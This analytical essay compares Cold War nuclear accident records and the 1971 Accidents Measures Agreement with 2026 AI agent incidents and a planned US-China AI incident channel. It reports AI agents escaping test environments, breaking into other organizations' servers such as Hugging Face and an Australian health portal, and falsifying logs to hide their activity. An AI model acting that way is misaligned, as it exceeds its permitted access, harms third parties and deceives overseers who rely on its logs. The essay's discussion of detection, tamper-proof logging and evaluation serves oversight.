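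Kelley also says that the Soviet Union was a hotbed for nuclear catastrophe. The two countries' nuclear records support this only in part. The known Soviet record was much worse for submarine reactors. But chance could explain the differences in accidents at processing plants and in weapon accidents that didn't involve aircraft, and the repeated bomber accidents with nuclear weapons aboard were American. Someone who predicted accidents from the political system alone would have been right about submarine reactors but badly wrong about bombers.

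### Chinese rules and American accidents

Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI, published "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." in *Time* in August 2025. He points out that Xi Jinping had warned a Politburo session of unprecedented risks from AI, and that China's national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Providers must pass a safety assessment before they offer generative AI to the public, and regulators had removed more than 3,500 products. Chinese researchers had also more than doubled their output of papers on the safety of the most advanced models within a year.

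Most of this happened after the 2023 essay. It partly answers Drexel's remark to Webster that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral, but it provides little evidence about accidents. The 3,500 products were mostly unlawful services and content, and the required assessments mostly cover what a chatbot may say. A company could pass them all and still test its agents in a badly isolated environment. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose work Drexel recommends in the interview, was more cautious than Tse. He wrote in 2024 that Beijing's concern about AI safety was rising quickly but remained tied to competition and the pursuit of better technology.

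The other reply starts from the American incidents of 2026, and people tend to imply it rather than argue it in full. For *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked specialists what a dangerous AI event between the two countries might look like. The article's two real examples, the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of an Australian health portal, both involved OpenAI's agents. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, evidently sees the urgent danger at home. She wants to "rein in frontier AI labs" and pause advanced development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

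The incidents weaken one part of Drexel and Kelley's case. Drexel and Kelley blame Chernobyl on "a failure of simple safety measures", which also fairly describes what happened at the American companies. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and Anthropic's test agents had internet access because of a configuration mistake. Both happened in a country with a free press and no state censorship of accidents. The claim that a country slightly behind takes the greatest risks also looks weaker, because the companies in front have produced the best-documented accidents.

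Still, the American incidents can't show that Chinese developers are more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic run enormous numbers of agents, and both searched their records after the Hugging Face attack. A developer that ran fewer agents or never searched its records would have a shorter list of incidents, even if it took worse precautions.

### Two effects of censorship

Drexel and Kelley criticize censorship on two grounds that need different evidence. First, if officials suppress reports of accidents, fewer are disclosed, and outsiders can learn very little from a short list. Second, if engineers never hear about accidents, they may repeat them, which would raise the underlying accident rate.

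The first claim can be put in numbers. Suppose that agents from Chinese developers had really broken into other organizations either 10 times or 30 times, and that each break-in had an independent 2 percent chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about 82 percent if there were 10 and about 55 percent if there were 30. An outsider who hears nothing should then lean toward the lower number, but only by odds of 1.5 to 1. If each break-in had a 30 percent chance of becoming public, hearing nothing would favor the lower number by more than 1,000 to 1. (These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real one.)

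Heavy censorship makes the Chinese list nearly useless as evidence of either safety or danger, so a short list isn't a sign of hidden disasters. Someone who thinks Chinese AI is dangerous needs another reason, and the second claim could provide one.

Chernobyl is a good example of safety lessons not reaching the people who needed them. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered fuel damage and released radioactivity. Tests in 1983 showed that lowering the control rods could briefly increase the power before reducing it. The designers knew about both problems, but the operators at Chernobyl apparently didn't understand the danger. When they pressed the shutdown button in April 1986, the falling rods helped set off the explosion. An international advisory group later criticized the poor exchange of safety information between Soviet designers and operators.

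A state can hide accidents from the public and still learn from them. Soviet citizens heard nothing about the two UR-100 missiles that exploded in 1967, yet the rocket forces set up a monitoring system and apparently had no further serious accidents with deployed missiles. Americans could read about the Goldsboro accident in the newspaper, but Sandia's safety engineers never saw many of the military's reports. The underlying accident rate depends most on whether reports reach someone who can fix the fault.

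After SARS, China built a national system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In the first weeks of COVID, though, local officials in Wuhan interfered with those reports. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents could fail in the same way if local officials or companies fear the consequences of a report.

Competitors also learn from each other's public disclosures. If a censor had blocked OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic might never have searched its records and found its own three incidents. This is the best evidence so far that Drexel and Kelley's second claim applies to AI, although it's only one case. Chinese engineers are not entirely cut off from each other, since the team behind ROME published what its agent had done. Nobody has measured how much censorship raises Chinese developers' accident rate, and counting public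 incidents can't measure it.

### Which nuclear checks could work

Outsiders learned most about Soviet accidents when the evidence was beyond Soviet control, such as fallout that crossed a border. An AI agent can also leave evidence abroad. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a server in Germany, the German owner would have logs that Chinese censors could not remove. The absence of known cases like this is therefore more informative than the absence of reports from inside China, but only slightly, because most of the victims in the American cases noticed nothing.

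Attributing an AI attack is harder than tracing fallout. Scientists used wind calculations to trace the 2017 ruthenium cloud to the southern Urals, but Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own logs whose agents had attacked it. Chinese companies also give away many of their models, so an attack that uses a Chinese model may have nothing to do with the company that made it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such attacks may be a serious problem, but they should be counted as misuse rather than as a Chinese laboratory's accidents.

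Exposure is easier to define for AI than for nuclear weapons, because computers can count every run. Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 23,500 test runs gives other developers a benchmark. A Chinese developer that reported no break-ins in 10,000 similar runs would not have shown that it was safer, since a developer with Anthropic's rate would have a 65 percent chance of the same result. It would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was lower than Anthropic's. The runs would also have to be comparable. An hour of writing code on an isolated machine carries a different risk from an hour of hacking practice with a live internet connection, just as a bomb in a depot carries a different risk from one on a B-52.

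Without the companies' own counts, outsiders have to use rough substitutes such as the number of advanced chips in each country. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best AI chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them. That would suggest less exposure in China, but chip counts don't measure how many agents are running or what those agents can reach. New American rules of November 16 restrict Chinese companies from renting computing power in overseas data centers. If the work moves to data centers inside China, foreign operators will no longer see how much computing their Chinese customers use, and outsiders will lose a possible source of information.

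A joint technical list would be harder to arrange now than the criticality list was in the 1990s. The specialists at Los Alamos and Obninsk were mostly describing old accidents in a country that no longer existed, and they still needed nearly eight years. American and Chinese AI companies are competitors today, and a list that took eight years would describe long-obsolete systems. The specialists described accidents without giving away weapon designs, and AI engineers could still do something similar by explaining how an agent got out of a test environment without revealing how they had trained it. Los Alamos published its own accidents for decades before any Russians joined in, and American AI companies could likewise start by publishing theirs.

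Outside evaluation is the one check that works better for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Foreigners could not test the safety of a Soviet warhead, but anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open model, put it in a simulated network alongside an American model, and count how often each one exceeds its instructions. That comparison doesn't depend on either company's honesty about past accidents, but it leaves out the developer's own precautions. A model that often exceeds its instructions may do less harm in a well-isolated laboratory than a model that seldom does so in a laboratory where somebody left the internet connected. Only an evaluator inside the company, with access to its logs, could judge both the model and the precautions.

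### Accidents that nobody notices

An exploding missile is hard to miss, and even the Mayak operator who hid his accident fell ill two days later. But an AI agent can enter another company's computers and leave without anyone noticing. Anthropic's oldest incident went unnoticed for months. For this type of accident, the formula for known accidents must also include the chance that somebody notices the accident before anyone can report it.

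Unlike nuclear weapons, the agents can also alter the evidence. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An investigator who relies on a company's logs therefore has to ask whether the company has withheld anything and whether the agents could have changed the logs.

Intact logs can record every command an AI agent gave and when, which can make them far better evidence than anything nuclear accident investigators had. Sandia's engineers, for example, had to work out from broken switches what had happened inside the Goldsboro bombs. If AI developers keep their logs in a form that agents can't edit, a later investigator could find accidents that everyone missed at the time.

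### The nuclear accident agreement of 1971

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about the most dangerous weapon accidents, but they never agreed to exchange lists of accidents. They made the promise to warn in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, which came out of the first strategic arms talks. Secretary of State William Rogers and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed it in Washington on September 30, 1971, and it had no end date.

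In the agreement, each country promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them as it thought necessary. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon then had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each also had to warn the other if missile detection systems picked up unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its territory toward the other country. Urgent messages would go over the hotline the two governments had set up in 1963.

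The agreement's threshold for reporting an accident closely resembles the American definition of a Nucflash, so neither country had to report an ordinary Broken Arrow, such as a bomber crash, a silo explosion or a depot fire. The Soviet government did tell Washington about the submarine K-219 in 1986, but the agreement did not clearly require it to.

The agreement added little to the accident record, but its purpose was to prevent a war started by misunderstanding. It provided for no inspections or publication, so historians could not use it to count accidents, and neither government could use it to check the other's safety.

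A less prominent clause is especially relevant to AI. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either country could ask the other for information if it thought this would help avert a nuclear war, without waiting for the other to come forward.

### The American-Chinese incident channel of 2026

Experts had called for something similar on AI for years. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) urged both countries to reduce the risk of AI accidents, particularly military ones, and described their distrust of each other. Retired Chinese military leaders told its author that they saw the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiations on autonomous weapons. American observers doubted that China was serious about those negotiations.

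In September 2026, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held within the trade talks, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The two countries' officials had held separate AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. On September 21, 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent said the two governments had agreed on a hotline, or "incident line", for AI safety incidents.

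On September 25, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House officially announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) summarizes the White House fact sheet, which also calls for the next exchange to take place by November. Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through a dialogue on AI "and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He added that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

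Neither government has said publicly which incidents would require a call. The specialists VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

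Triolo's threshold would cover break-ins like those of 2026 if they reached the other country's systems. Chan's would probably cover none of the known cases, and the channel might go unused for years, like much of the 1971 agreement. A low threshold would give each government some idea of the other's accident rate. It would also produce many more reports, and each government might worry that the other was using them to find weaknesses.

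Governments can share only the incidents they know about. Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The American reporting duty now in force comes from California, and no general federal law appears to require companies to tell the US government. China has national deadlines for reporting cyberattacks, so its government might hear from a Chinese victim before the US government heard from the American company whose agent was responsible. Australia learned about its Medicare breach from an OpenAI email almost a month after the company's security team had documented it, a delay that a hotline between governments would not have shortened.

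The channel would be more useful if it included the 1971 right to ask questions. Hugging Face knew it was under attack several days before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American attack. They would have had good reason to ask Washington at once whether an American company had lost control of something, and American officials would have needed a quick way to find out.

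On November 10, Bessent described wider plans, saying he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

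Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. The next day Trump announced an agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, whereas the 1971 agreement was a signed text that each government could hold the other to.

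The White House had promised a formal exchange by November, separate from the leaders' conversation. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that officials scheduled it for November 27 after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. Whether the exchange took place is unconfirmed.
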